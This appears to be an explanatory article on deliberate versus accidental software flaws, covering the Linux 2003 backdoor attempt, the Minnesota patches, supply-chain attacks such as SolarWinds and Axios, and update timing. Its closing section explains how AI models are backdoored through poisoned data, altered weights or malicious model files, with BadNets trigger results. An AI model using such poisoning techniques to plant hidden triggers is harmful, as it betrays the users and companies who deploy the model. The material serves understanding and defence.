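Suppose an engineer at a camera company adds an account called "debug", with a fixed password, so factory staff can test each camera. The engineer means to delete it before the cameras go on sale, but forgets. Years later a researcher finds it.

This is an intentional backdoor by Thomas and Francillon's rule, since the code explicitly checks for the password and lets the visitor in. They classify a similar real case the same way, a Quanta router that gave full control to anyone who sent it the text "HELODBG", which looks like "hello, debug". The engineer could object that the account was never part of the camera they meant to sell, and the definitions don't specify whether the developer's system is what the programmer wrote or what the programmer meant to ship. But there is a practical reason to apply the rule strictly. Thomas complains that many manufacturers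 dismiss reported backdoors as accidents or leftover debugging features, and outsiders can rarely check.

Zdziarski's tests are less conclusive. The account meets the consent and access tests, because the camera's owner never agreed to it and anyone with the password can control the camera. The intent test is harder to apply, as it was for file relay, a real Apple service that let a paired computer copy data from older iPhones without the encryption the owner had set for backups. Apple said the service was for diagnostics and disabled it in later versions. Zdziarski thought it met the consent and access tests, but could be either a backdoor for engineers or "a bad day of engineering", depending on whether Apple had meant to defeat the encryption.

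The debug account is a backdoor because someone added it on purpose, but this does not show that anyone meant to use it on customers. That would require other evidence, such as records of company staff logging in to customers' cameras. If the company learned of the account and left it in the next model, it could no longer claim that it had forgotten to remove it.

### Two kinds of bugdoor

The word "bugdoor" has two meanings. It can mean a bug that someone wrote on purpose, also called a deniable backdoor. New America's *Not Every Huawei Flaw Is a Backdoor* (2019), an article about the Chinese equipment maker, instead uses it for an accidental bug that someone found and left in place to exploit.

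In the second sense, the programmer makes an honest mistake and the intent comes later. The code's history would show only the mistake, so evidence of bad faith would have to come from bug reports, internal messages or people who were there. New America considers it nearly impossible to tell such a bugdoor from a common vulnerability without good human sources.

A bug that the vendor itself leaves open is not strictly a zero-day, but no fix is coming. A slow fix alone, like PHP's, does not make a flaw a bugdoor.

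### What the 2003 attack on Linux left behind

In 2003, Linux's developers kept the official source code of the kernel, the core of the operating system, in a program called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so the project also automatically copied the code to another system, CVS. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* describes how, on 5 November, Larry McVoy noticed a change in the CVS copy with no link to a record of its approval. The change was not in the official version. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and added it.

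The change added two lines to a function that programs use to wait for something to happen. The lines looked like a check that returned an error if a program combined two options incorrectly while running as user 0, the administrator with full control of the system. In the C programming language, "== 0" tests whether a value is zero, while "= 0" sets it to zero. The new code used "= 0", so any program that called the function with those two options would become the administrator.

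McVoy had spotted the missing record but not the missing equals sign. When another developer asked on the mailing list whether this was an attempt at a backdoor, McVoy (2003) replied, "It sure does. [...] Good eyes, I missed that."

Typing one equals sign instead of two is among the most common slips in C, so the investigators needed more than the slip itself. They had several kinds of evidence, of very different strength:

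- The lines had no apparent legitimate use. The next line of the function overwrote the error they were supposed to return. A commenter on the Princeton CITP article adds that the two options were harmless together, so there was no reason to forbid the administrator to combine them. Even with the second equals sign, the check would have been pointless.
- Tomas Szepe (2003) pointed out extra parentheses that stopped the compiler, the program that translates the code, from warning about the single equals sign. This clue is weaker than it looks, because the line would not have compiled without them, and many programmers add them out of habit.
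- The change had bypassed the approval process. Nobody had a good reason to edit an automatic copy by hand, and this is the strongest evidence of the three.

The history was much less useful for finding the culprit. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003), the CVS record falsely listed David Miller, a long-standing Linux developer, and the culprit is still unknown. Thomas and Francillon nevertheless cite this case as one where the records identify both the moment of insertion and the author. In *An attempt to backdoor the kernel*, a reader's comment on a news site, iabervon (2003) described a worse possibility, in which a trusted developer copied the altered file and submitted the lines with their own work. The trail would then have ended at an innocent person.

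False names are still easy to use. *Attributing Open Source Contributions Is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 important projects on GitHub and found that 85.9% of them accept contributions in a way attackers could abuse. Developers can sign their changes with a cryptographic key to prove who made them, but 95.4% of users had never done so. Even a valid signature only links a change to a key, so Jia Tan could have signed every change to XZ without revealing who Tan was or what Tan wanted.

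For programs whose source code is secret, Thomas and Francillon suggest comparing versions to find when the flaw appeared, then asking whether that change had a legitimate reason. They also see a sign of intent in code that only raises a user's privileges and that the program never reaches in normal operation. They concede that all these methods rely on human judgement and can't prove intent. Testimony and leaked documents sometimes give stronger evidence of intent, as the Snowden documents did for Dual_EC.

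### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux's developers deliberately flawed patches under false names. Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, wanted to know whether a stranger could add a vulnerability to the kernel through a small patch that looked useful. Many vulnerabilities need several conditions at once, and a large program has many places where only one is missing and a minor patch can supply it.

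Wu and Lu traced 138 catalogued kernel vulnerabilities to minor patches written in good faith. One of these patches, an apparently sensible repair to error handling, created a flaw that lasted five years. A reviewer who had seen only that patch could not have told whether the developer was careless or malicious.

According to the paper, the researchers waited for a maintainer to approve each patch by email, then immediately revealed the flaw and supplied a correct version. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on humans and exempted it from review.

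Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that two false accounts submitted five patches, three of which contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because they had noticed the bug. Kernel Recipes (2025), a set of conference slides, describes another patch that the researchers had meant to be flawed. They had misunderstood the code, so the patch was a valid improvement, and the maintainers accepted it. They removed it later because of the false name. The vulnerability was intended but existed only in the developer's system, a combination that Thomas and Francillon's three classes do not cover.

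The more revealing mistake about intent came in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable versions, took a poor patch from Aditya Pakki, also at Minnesota, for a deliberately bad one. LWN, a news site about Linux, quotes Kroah-Hartman's reply: "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches." He then banned the whole university from contributing. He was an expert with the code in front of him and had good reason to be suspicious, but he guessed wrong. Two days later, Linux's technical advisory board said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the board, later agreed that the developers should have separated the deliberate flaws more clearly from the accidental ones.

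The main objection to the study was that the maintainers had never agreed to take part. In December 2020, Sarah Jamie Lewis and other security researchers argued in a letter to the conference that had accepted the paper, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study was an experiment on human subjects. One of them wrote in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that wasting people's time without their consent harms them, and that researchers who deceive their subjects need independent oversight.

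In a letter quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, the Minnesota researchers replied that maintainers would have been on the lookout if they had been asked for permission. Another commenter on LWN thought comparisons with medical experiments were overblown, and pointed out that a real attacker would not have confessed afterwards.

The experiment depended on surprise, but the researchers could still have asked the kernel's leaders for approval first, just as companies get a senior manager's approval before sending fake phishing emails to test their staff. Wu and Lu (2021) accepted much of this when they withdrew the paper, writing that they should have worked with the Linux community beforehand. The University of Minnesota also apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering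 confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The experiment was also weak evidence, because the sample was tiny and none of the patches with real bugs got into the kernel.

### How much a flaw should change the odds

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that someone planted a flaw. They multiply their earlier odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of planted flaws that show the evidence divided by the share of unplanted flaws that show it. "Planted" here means that someone wanted the finished product to contain a secret way in, so a forgotten debug account counts as unplanted.

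The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose one serious flaw in 1,000 is planted, so the starting odds are 1 to 999.

| What the investigator finds | Share of planted flaws | Share of unplanted flaws | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 0.1% |
| An ordinary memory bug | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.13% |
| An undocumented master password, if forgotten ones are very rare | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 | 75% |
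| The same password, if forgotten ones are less rare | 30% | 0.2% | 150 | 13% |

The memory bug barely changes the odds that the flaw was planted, because both saboteurs and careless programmers produce such bugs. The master password raises those odds a great deal, but the final estimate depends heavily on how often companies forget to remove test accounts. The more often they do, the more believable "we left it in by mistake" becomes, even when a company is lying.

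Evidence from outside the code can make even an ordinary bug suspicious. Suppose that one planted flaw in ten bypassed the approval process, as the 2003 change did, but only one unplanted flaw in 100,000 did. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, which raises the probability that the memory bug was planted from 0.13% to about 93%. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among planted flaws and among unplanted ones.

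The starting odds that a flaw was planted matter too, and Kroah-Hartman was right to raise them for a group that had already sent bad patches on purpose. But the group also made many honest mistakes. The advisory board re-examined 435 of the university's accepted changes, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 39 needed fixing and later changes had already fixed another 25. With 64 accidental flaws and three planted ones, a flaw in a Minnesota patch was about 20 times more likely to be accidental than planted. Kroah-Hartman did not have these figures when he sent his reply.

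### Does intent matter to a defender?

There is a good argument that defenders should ignore intent. An attacker can use a vulnerability whatever its origin, and a server's owner needs the same update in either case. The urgency depends on how much damage the flaw allows and whether anyone is exploiting it. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the 2003 Linux change, in CIRCL's *CVE-2003-1161* (2005), alongside thousands of honest mistakes. Investigating motives takes time and is often inconclusive, and a wrong guess can drive away people who were helping. Honest flaws are also far more common, so improving the review of all code would probably prevent more harm than searching for malicious contributors.

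This argument is right about the first few hours, because nobody should delay a repair to debate why it is necessary. It fails afterwards, because removing a planted flaw does not deal with whoever planted it. Defenders who find an honest mistake should look for the same kind of error elsewhere, but if the flaw was planted, they have to check everything else that person could have changed, including code that looks unrelated. The advisory board therefore reviewed all 435 Minnesota changes, with help from 95 developers by Kernel Recipes' count, and found 349 of them correct. Deleting everything from the university, as some people suggested, would have brought back many bugs that those changes had fixed.

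Intent also affects whether to trust the repair. A developer who made an honest mistake is often the best person to correct it, but Jia Tan used supposed fixes to protect the XZ backdoor. New America distinguishes vendors that plant flaws for a government, vendors that knowingly leave them open, and vendors that write bad software. It suggests banning equipment from the first two until they change their behaviour. With a careless vendor, a customer might keep the equipment away from the most sensitive parts of a network and demand better engineering.

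The law usually punishes deliberate sabotage more severely than carelessness, which gives anyone planting a flaw another reason to make it look like a mistake. Zdziarski leaves negligence to the courts and admits that it is hard to show that a maker left a mechanism vulnerable on purpose. Wu and Lu proposed that contributors promise not to introduce bugs intentionally, but a saboteur would make that promise too, and a project would still have to prove intent to enforce it. A simpler rule for hidden passwords would hold companies responsible for any undocumented account they ship, whatever the reason. Customers would not have to prove a motive, and companies would have an incentive to look for forgotten accounts before anyone else found them.

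How much evidence a defender needs depends on what they plan to do with it. A 13% chance that a programmer planted a master password is high enough to justify reading the rest of their work, but far too low to justify accusing them in public.

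## Why software supply chains need two separate risk assessments

Most programs consist largely of code that other people wrote, and a company that uses such code can rarely investigate every author's intentions. It still has to estimate both the risk that an author made a serious mistake and the risk that somebody will deliberately use a component to deliver hostile code. These risks have different causes, so a component can be fairly safe from one and badly exposed to the other.

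### How one program comes to depend on hundreds of others

A developer who needs a common function, such as sending web requests, usually installs a ready-made package instead of writing the code. Packages come from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. Each package has its own dependencies, which are the other packages it needs to work. If a program uses ten packages, each of those uses five more, and each of those uses another five, the program depends on 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 packages, less any overlap, and the developer chose only ten of them.

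*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular GitHub projects that deliberately delayed their updates had a median of 187 dependencies, compared with 91.5 for the rest. Kokkonis and colleagues write that the vast majority of modern software relies on thousands of outside components.

New versions can also enter a program without anyone choosing them. A project typically specifies a range of versions for each package, such as 1.13.6 up to but not including 2.0.0, and its package manager installs the newest version in that range.

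A program inherits a flaw when a component's developers make a mistake, but hostile code gets in when someone deliberately adds it to a component or an update. Attackers can do this by stealing a developer's account, by compromising the build system (the computers that turn source code into finished releases), or by becoming maintainers themselves, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils. These are all supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through a component, tool or update they trust.

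| | Inherited mistake | Inserted code |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it likely? | Complicated code, risky features and too little testing | Many users to reach through accounts or build systems that are easy to take over |
| Who can use it? | Anyone who finds it | Whoever the attacker's design lets in, often only the attacker |
| How do people find it? | Testing, audits and researchers' reports | Odd behaviour, or a release that doesn't match its source code |
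| What ends it? | Installing a repaired version | Removing the release, replacing stolen passwords and keys, and getting the intruder out |

### Log4Shell, an inherited mistake

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep logs, for example of failed logins. In 2013, its developers accepted a feature that let a log entry contain a "lookup", a short instruction that Log4j replaced with information from elsewhere, including another computer. They did not foresee what would happen if a stranger wrote the instruction.

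An attacker only had to make a program log some text, such as a username or a Minecraft chat message. If the text contained a lookup that pointed to the attacker's server, Log4j contacted that server, and many programs then downloaded and ran code from it.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Log4j's developers on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December under the name Log4Shell. The internet company Cloudflare later found that someone had tried to exploit it on 1 December. The developers already knew about the flaw by then, so it was a zero-day only in the looser sense. After the announcement, anyone could copy the attack, and criminals and state spies soon began using it.

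Fixing Log4j was much easier than getting the fix to everyone. The first fix was incomplete, and the developers published three more releases the same month. Google counted over 35,000 affected packages in the main Java registry, most of which used Log4j only through another package. Their maintainers often had to wait for that other package to be updated first. In 2022, a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

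### SolarWinds, an inserted backdoor

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to monitor their networks. In 2019, intruders broke into the company, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to SLSA, a project that sets security standards for producing software, they installed an implant on the build system that added hostile code during each build.

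When the system started building Orion, the implant swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original, so a developer who read the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result as its own work, and up to 18,000 customers installed it from March 2020.

The intruders chose Orion because it already had wide access to its customers' networks, and the number of mistakes in its code hardly mattered. The backdoor received commands through an internet domain that the intruders controlled, so in practice other attackers could not use it. The intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

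The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. An early clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy then took over the intruders' domain and used it to shut down copies of the backdoor. SolarWinds also released a clean version of its software. But neither step removed intruders who had already moved to other parts of a victim's network, so those victims had to search everything the intruders could have reached.

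### Two package attacks in 2026

Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. On 31 March 2026, attackers used the account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, to publish two malicious releases. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes how they gained access. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, they claimed that something on his computer was out of date and offered an "update" that was actually malware.

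The first poisoned release contained the same Axios code as the previous version, plus one new dependency whose name resembled that of a legitimate package. Axios's own code never contained a backdoor, but when someone installed Axios, npm automatically ran the new package's installation script, which downloaded another implant and then deleted the evidence.

According to Saayman's timeline, reproduced on an Openwall mailing list, outsiders noticed the attack about 40 minutes after the first release, but the attackers used the stolen account to delete the outsiders' warnings. Another maintainer had fewer permissions than the attackers and had to ask npm for help. The releases stayed up for about three hours. Axios averages about 1.8 million downloads in that time, though many would have been of older versions. Bugs in the attackers' code also limited the damage. Their Windows implant never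 started its main routine, and the Linux one crashed in the isolated environments where companies often run automated builds.

In May, attackers poisoned TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools, without stealing anyone's password. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains how:

1. The attacker proposed a change that looked harmless. TanStack's automated system ran the proposed code with more permissions than a stranger's code should have had.
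2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time.
3. The maintainers accepted some unrelated changes, which started a normal release, and the build loaded the poisoned cache.
4. The malicious files took the temporary credential that allowed the build system to publish packages, and used it to publish 84 bad versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

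The malware stole passwords and keys, then used them to try to poison other packages that its victims maintained. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack later acknowledged that if the attack had not accidentally broken some tests, it might have lasted much longer.

Cleaning up took victims far longer. The attack reached the software company Grafana Labs on 11 May, but Mandiant, the security firm it brought in, did not start investigating until 1 June. Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana delivered to its users.

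This kind of worm can spread widely because each stolen account gives it more packages to poison. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports one from August 2026. The two billion monthly installs indicate how popular the packages were, not how many people installed a poisoned version.

### Why a count of known flaws is a poor test of trust

Buyers sometimes compare products by how many vulnerabilities the public catalogue lists for each. If one supplier has 200 entries and another has five, the first may have written worse code, but its product may also be larger or attract more attention from researchers. The first supplier may also publish every flaw its staff find, while its competitor fixes flaws without disclosing them. The count is therefore only a rough guide to accidental flaws, and a worse one to backdoors.

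The number of listed flaws in a supplier's products is weak evidence of whether the supplier would plant a backdoor. It should change a buyer's suspicions only if dishonest suppliers tend to have more or fewer listed flaws than honest ones, and there is no obvious reason they would. A company that plants a backdoor for a government may employ excellent engineers and remove every accidental bug it can, partly to keep rival spies out. A buyer who worries about sabotage would learn more by asking which governments can give the supplier orders, how many people must approve a release, and whether outsiders can check the product against its source code.

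A badly written product deserves closer examination for backdoors. A supplier that is careless with code is probably careless with passwords and build servers too, which would make it easier for an outsider to insert a backdoor. A deliberate bug is also easier to hide among many accidental ones. But bad code only helps in judging how easily someone could hijack the supplier, not whether the supplier is honest.

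The catalogue also mixes mistakes with inserted code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) covers all 84 versions poisoned with the TanStack malware in one entry, the same as a single programming error would get. Its remedy for the package it describes is to upgrade to version 1.167.72 or later. That would usually be enough for an ordinary bug, but it does not cancel keys the malware has already stolen. After the Axios attack, CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) told affected organisations to check their systems and networks for signs of a break-in.

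### Defences against mistakes

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, prevent most memory errors, including the kind behind PHP2Shell. Java checks for these errors as the program runs, while Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause them. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors, so using a memory-safe language can prevent a large share of accidental flaws.

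A memory-safe language would not have prevented Log4Shell, because Log4j was already written in Java and the attack never corrupted memory. A fuzzer that looked only for crashes would probably have missed the flaw for the same reason. People had to notice that a feature was dangerous even though it worked as its developers intended. Patching eventually fixed the flaw, but only where owners knew they had Log4j and could get an updated version of the product that contained it.

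None of this offers much protection against insertion. An attacker can write a backdoor in Rust, and an automatic update can deliver one.

### Defences against insertion

If a project's server refuses each change until someone other than its author reviews and approves it, one stolen account is no longer enough to alter the source code. This requirement would probably have stopped the intruder in the 2021 PHP incident if the server had been secure. Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard covers how projects manage their source code, as well as how they build it. A reviewer may still miss a well-disguised flaw, and review doesn't stop attackers who avoid the official source code, as they did at SolarWinds and Axios.

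Digital signatures let users check that nobody has changed a release since its publisher signed it. If an attacker alters the file on a download site, the check fails. At SolarWinds, however, intruders changed the Orion software before the company signed it, so customers' computers correctly confirmed that the malicious update came from SolarWinds.

Build provenance covers an earlier stage, recording which source code a release came from and which system built it. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero. Level 1 requires this record, Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 requires that service to resist tampering during the build. In an earlier attack on Webmin, a tool for managing servers, the intruder made the build system use source files that did not match the official ones. According to SLSA, a compliant build server would have recorded where the files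 really came from, so users could have noticed the mismatch.

Checking provenance could also have stopped the poisoned Axios release. npm had a record showing that an automated build on GitHub had published the previous version, but it had no such record for the poisoned version because the attackers had published it directly from Saayman's account. Software that required this record would have rejected the release.

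The provenance record for the malicious TanStack release was accurate, because the project's real build system had produced the release. SLSA (2026) argues that the build did not meet the Level 3 rules, because one build had poisoned a cache that another used and the attacker's code had reached a credential it should not have been able to access. This defends the standard but does little to help a user who sees a valid record and can't inspect the build system behind it. The problem has since recurred. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions from August, all with valid provenance, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another case from September.

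Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust any single build system. Developers first remove anything that makes the output vary, such as build timestamps. Several independent parties then build the same source and check that the results are identical, bit for bit. This comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, since only the company's own build system was adding it. It could not have exposed the XZ backdoor if everyone built from the official download package, because every builder would have run the same malicious script. Customers also can't easily use the method when a supplier keeps its source code secret.

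### Defences against both

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every component in a product and its version. On the day Log4Shell was announced, a company with accurate lists could have searched them for Log4j instead of searching its systems one by one, as many companies without lists had to. A list also helps after an attack like the one on Axios, because it shows which products included the poisoned version. But it can't reveal a flaw that nobody knows about. And because the SolarWinds backdoor was in Orion itself, a list of Orion's components would have looked normal.

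Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. If a server could not open connections to unknown computers, Log4j could not have fetched an attacker's code from one, and the SolarWinds backdoor would have had trouble reaching its makers. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* recommends turning off installation scripts in automated builds where possible, which would have blocked the Axios implant there. Defenders can use least privilege without knowing whether a flaw was a mistake. It is weakest for programs that need a lot of access, such as network monitors and build systems, and attackers choose those programs because of that access.

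### When to install an update

Installing updates immediately reduces exposure to known coding mistakes, but it can also bring in malicious releases before anyone has examined them. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which had over two billion weekly downloads combined. According to GitHub, the malicious versions were available for about two hours, which is long enough for an automatic update tool to download one.

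Delaying an update can be just as dangerous when it repairs a serious flaw. React2Shell, a flaw in the popular web toolkit React, became public on 3 December 2025. Moses, Amazon's head of security, reports that groups linked to China were trying to exploit it within hours.

Whether to install an update at once or wait depends on the update. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 releases are poisoned and that people catch 80% of those within a week. Waiting a week then cuts the risk of installing a poisoned release from 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. But if the update also repairs a known flaw, each day of waiting adds some chance that an attacker will exploit that flaw. The numbers in the table are illustrative and treat break-ins through poisoned releases and through known flaws as equally harmful.

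| What the update repairs | Risk if installed at once | Risk after waiting 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| No security flaw | 10 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| A flaw with a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of attack | 10 in 100,000 | 72 in 100,000 |
| A flaw with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of attack | 10 in 100,000 | 700 in 100,000 |

Under these assumptions, waiting makes sense only if the daily chance of attack is below about one in 90,000. Routine updates should therefore wait, but fixes for flaws that attackers are likely to exploit should be installed without delay.

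The 80% figure has some basis. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a count by the developer William Woodruff, who examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. Datadog notes that even a 12-hour wait would have blocked the Axios attack and an earlier one called s1ngularity. But ten well-known cases are a small sample that can't include undiscovered attacks.

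insanitybit (2025), a blogger, disputes the claim that the evidence proves waiting works, and argues that older remedies already exist for stolen passwords and for software with too much access. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that age is a weak substitute for checking whether a package is safe. Sonatype sells tools for such checks, but the point is sound. Attackers can respond by keeping their code inactive until the waiting period is over. Some already go unnoticed for years. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

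If everybody waited, some poisoned releases would also take longer to discover, because ordinary use exposes some attacks, as the broken tests at TanStack show. But the Axios and TanStack cases suggest that others would still be found, since outside researchers spotted both attacks within an hour. Security companies scan new packages whether or not their customers have installed them.

Most current advice favours waiting three to seven days before installing routine updates. Several package managers have added a setting for this, including pnpm and Yarn in September 2025 (Willison, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing a routine update but proposes security fixes immediately. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had set their own waiting period by the end of April 2026. Seven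 days was the most common choice, but Tanaka and colleagues stress that nobody has shown any particular period to be best.

AI makes delay more dangerous because it helps attackers turn a published repair into an exploit. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes an attack on print-management servers that began on August 31. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at two flaws that had been public for four days, so anyone who had waited a week to install the repair would have been exposed. The agents went from an empty workspace to their first real victim in under four hours, and the security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

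Some flaws are harder to exploit. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports more than 209,000 attempts on its decoy servers in the week after the PHP2Shell announcement, but only two succeeded, both from the same address. However, a company has to decide on an update before anyone knows how hard the flaw will be to exploit.

Faster exploitation also affects updates that look routine. Developers sometimes fix a security flaw without announcing it, and an attacker with AI can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Suppose one routine update in 100 contains such a fix, and the flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked each day. Waiting seven days to update then adds about 7 in 100,000 to the risk, which cancels most of the benefit in the first row of the table. Waiting three days adds about 3 in 100,000. The shorter wait is better if people catch nearly as many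 poisoned releases in three days as in seven, which seems likely because they caught the best-known ones within hours.

Urgent repairs need a separate process. An attacker could describe a poisoned release as a security fix to get people to skip the usual wait before installing it, so a company should rely on an independent advisory that names the flaw and the repaired version. If the affected system is open to the internet, the company should then test and install the repair within hours. If that is impossible, it can switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the system, as the owners of hundreds of websites did on the day of the PHP2Shell release.

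## How a backdoor is planted in an AI model

Training an AI model is expensive, so many companies build products by adapting models that strangers trained and posted on public sites. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model. If the backdoor is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, reviewing the source code will not reveal it.

### Why there is no line of code to inspect

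Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into code and weights (large tables of numbers). The code performs the same kind of arithmetic for every input. The weights determine the output, so two models can run on identical code while one translates French and the other writes software.

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds further numbers, applies a simple function and passes the results on. In an image classifier, the input is a list of brightness values and the output is a score for each possible answer. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values, compares the model's answers on many examples with the right answers, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

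Suppose the last step of a model that reads road signs gives "speed limit" a score of 1 and "stop" a score of 3 − 5c, where c is 1 if there is a yellow square on the sign and 0 if not. The model reads an ordinary stop sign correctly, because "stop" wins by 3 to 1. With a yellow square, the score for "stop" falls to −2 and "speed limit" wins. The whole backdoor is the number −5, which is easy to spot here only because c has a name and the formula is short. A large model has billions of unnamed weights, and its response to a yellow square may be spread over thousands that it also uses for legitimate tasks. A model's weights contain nothing comparable to the readable password in the D-Link router's software.

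### Three ways in

An attacker can tamper with a model at three points.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Where the hostile part ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Some of the examples the model learns from | In the weights, because training puts it there |
| Altered weights | The training process or the finished numbers | In the weights |
| Malicious code in a model file | The file that stores the model | In code that runs on the user's computer |

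The third route is an ordinary software attack. According to Microsoft, an attacker can put malware in a model file or its accompanying information, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. This is possible because some file formats store both the model's weights and instructions for rebuilding the model. Malware scanners look for such code, and developers can use formats that hold only numbers. But a malware scan will pass a model with poisoned weights, because the file contains no hostile program. A signature on the file shows who published it but not what the model learned.

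*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines the terms for the first two routes. It groups attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, among others. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, while in model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's weights. A backdoor poisoning attack makes the model do something the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Poisoning does not always create a backdoor, because other poisoning attacks only make a model worse in general or wrong about a few chosen inputs.

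A company can train on poisoned web pages and release a backdoored model without knowing it. The backdoor is then also a zero-day in the strict sense.

### Data poisoning step by step

In the road-sign example, an attack through the training data would work like this:

1. The attacker takes pictures of stop signs, adds a yellow square to each and labels them "speed limit".
2. These examples enter the training data among many ordinary, correctly labelled ones.
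3. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the examples. Since the yellow square reliably predicts the false label, the model learns to respond to it.
4. The finished model reads ordinary signs correctly, because most of its examples were honest.
5. When somebody puts a yellow square on a stop sign, the model reads it as a speed limit.

Researchers judge a backdoored model by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. If a model reads 900 of 1,000 ordinary signs correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If the trigger is a yellow square and the model reads 930 of 1,000 stop signs with yellow squares as speed limits, its attack success rate is 93%. Both measures are necessary, because a model that always answered "speed limit" would have a perfect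 attack success rate but low clean accuracy. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

### BadNets, 2017

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought this kind of attack to wide attention. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a researcher named Geigel had already hidden a triggered payload in a neural network's weights in 2013.

Gu and colleagues started with a model that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every ordinary image. They tested all 90 ways of making the model misread one digit as another. In every case, the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger, and the error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

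They then tested American road signs with three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The model with the flower backdoor was slightly more accurate on ordinary signs than the model without a backdoor, so a buyer comparing them by accuracy would have preferred it. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

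Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive if a buyer retrained the model's last layers to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A model adapted from an original without the backdoor scored 70.2% on the same triggered signs, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. The researchers then strengthened it by changing some weights directly. This reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, a drop that a careful buyer might have noticed.

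The backdoor left a trace in some groups of artificial neurons, the network's small units of calculation, which were active only when the trigger was present. The researchers found these groups by comparing images with and without the trigger, but a defender would not know the trigger and so could not make that comparison.

### The 250-document study

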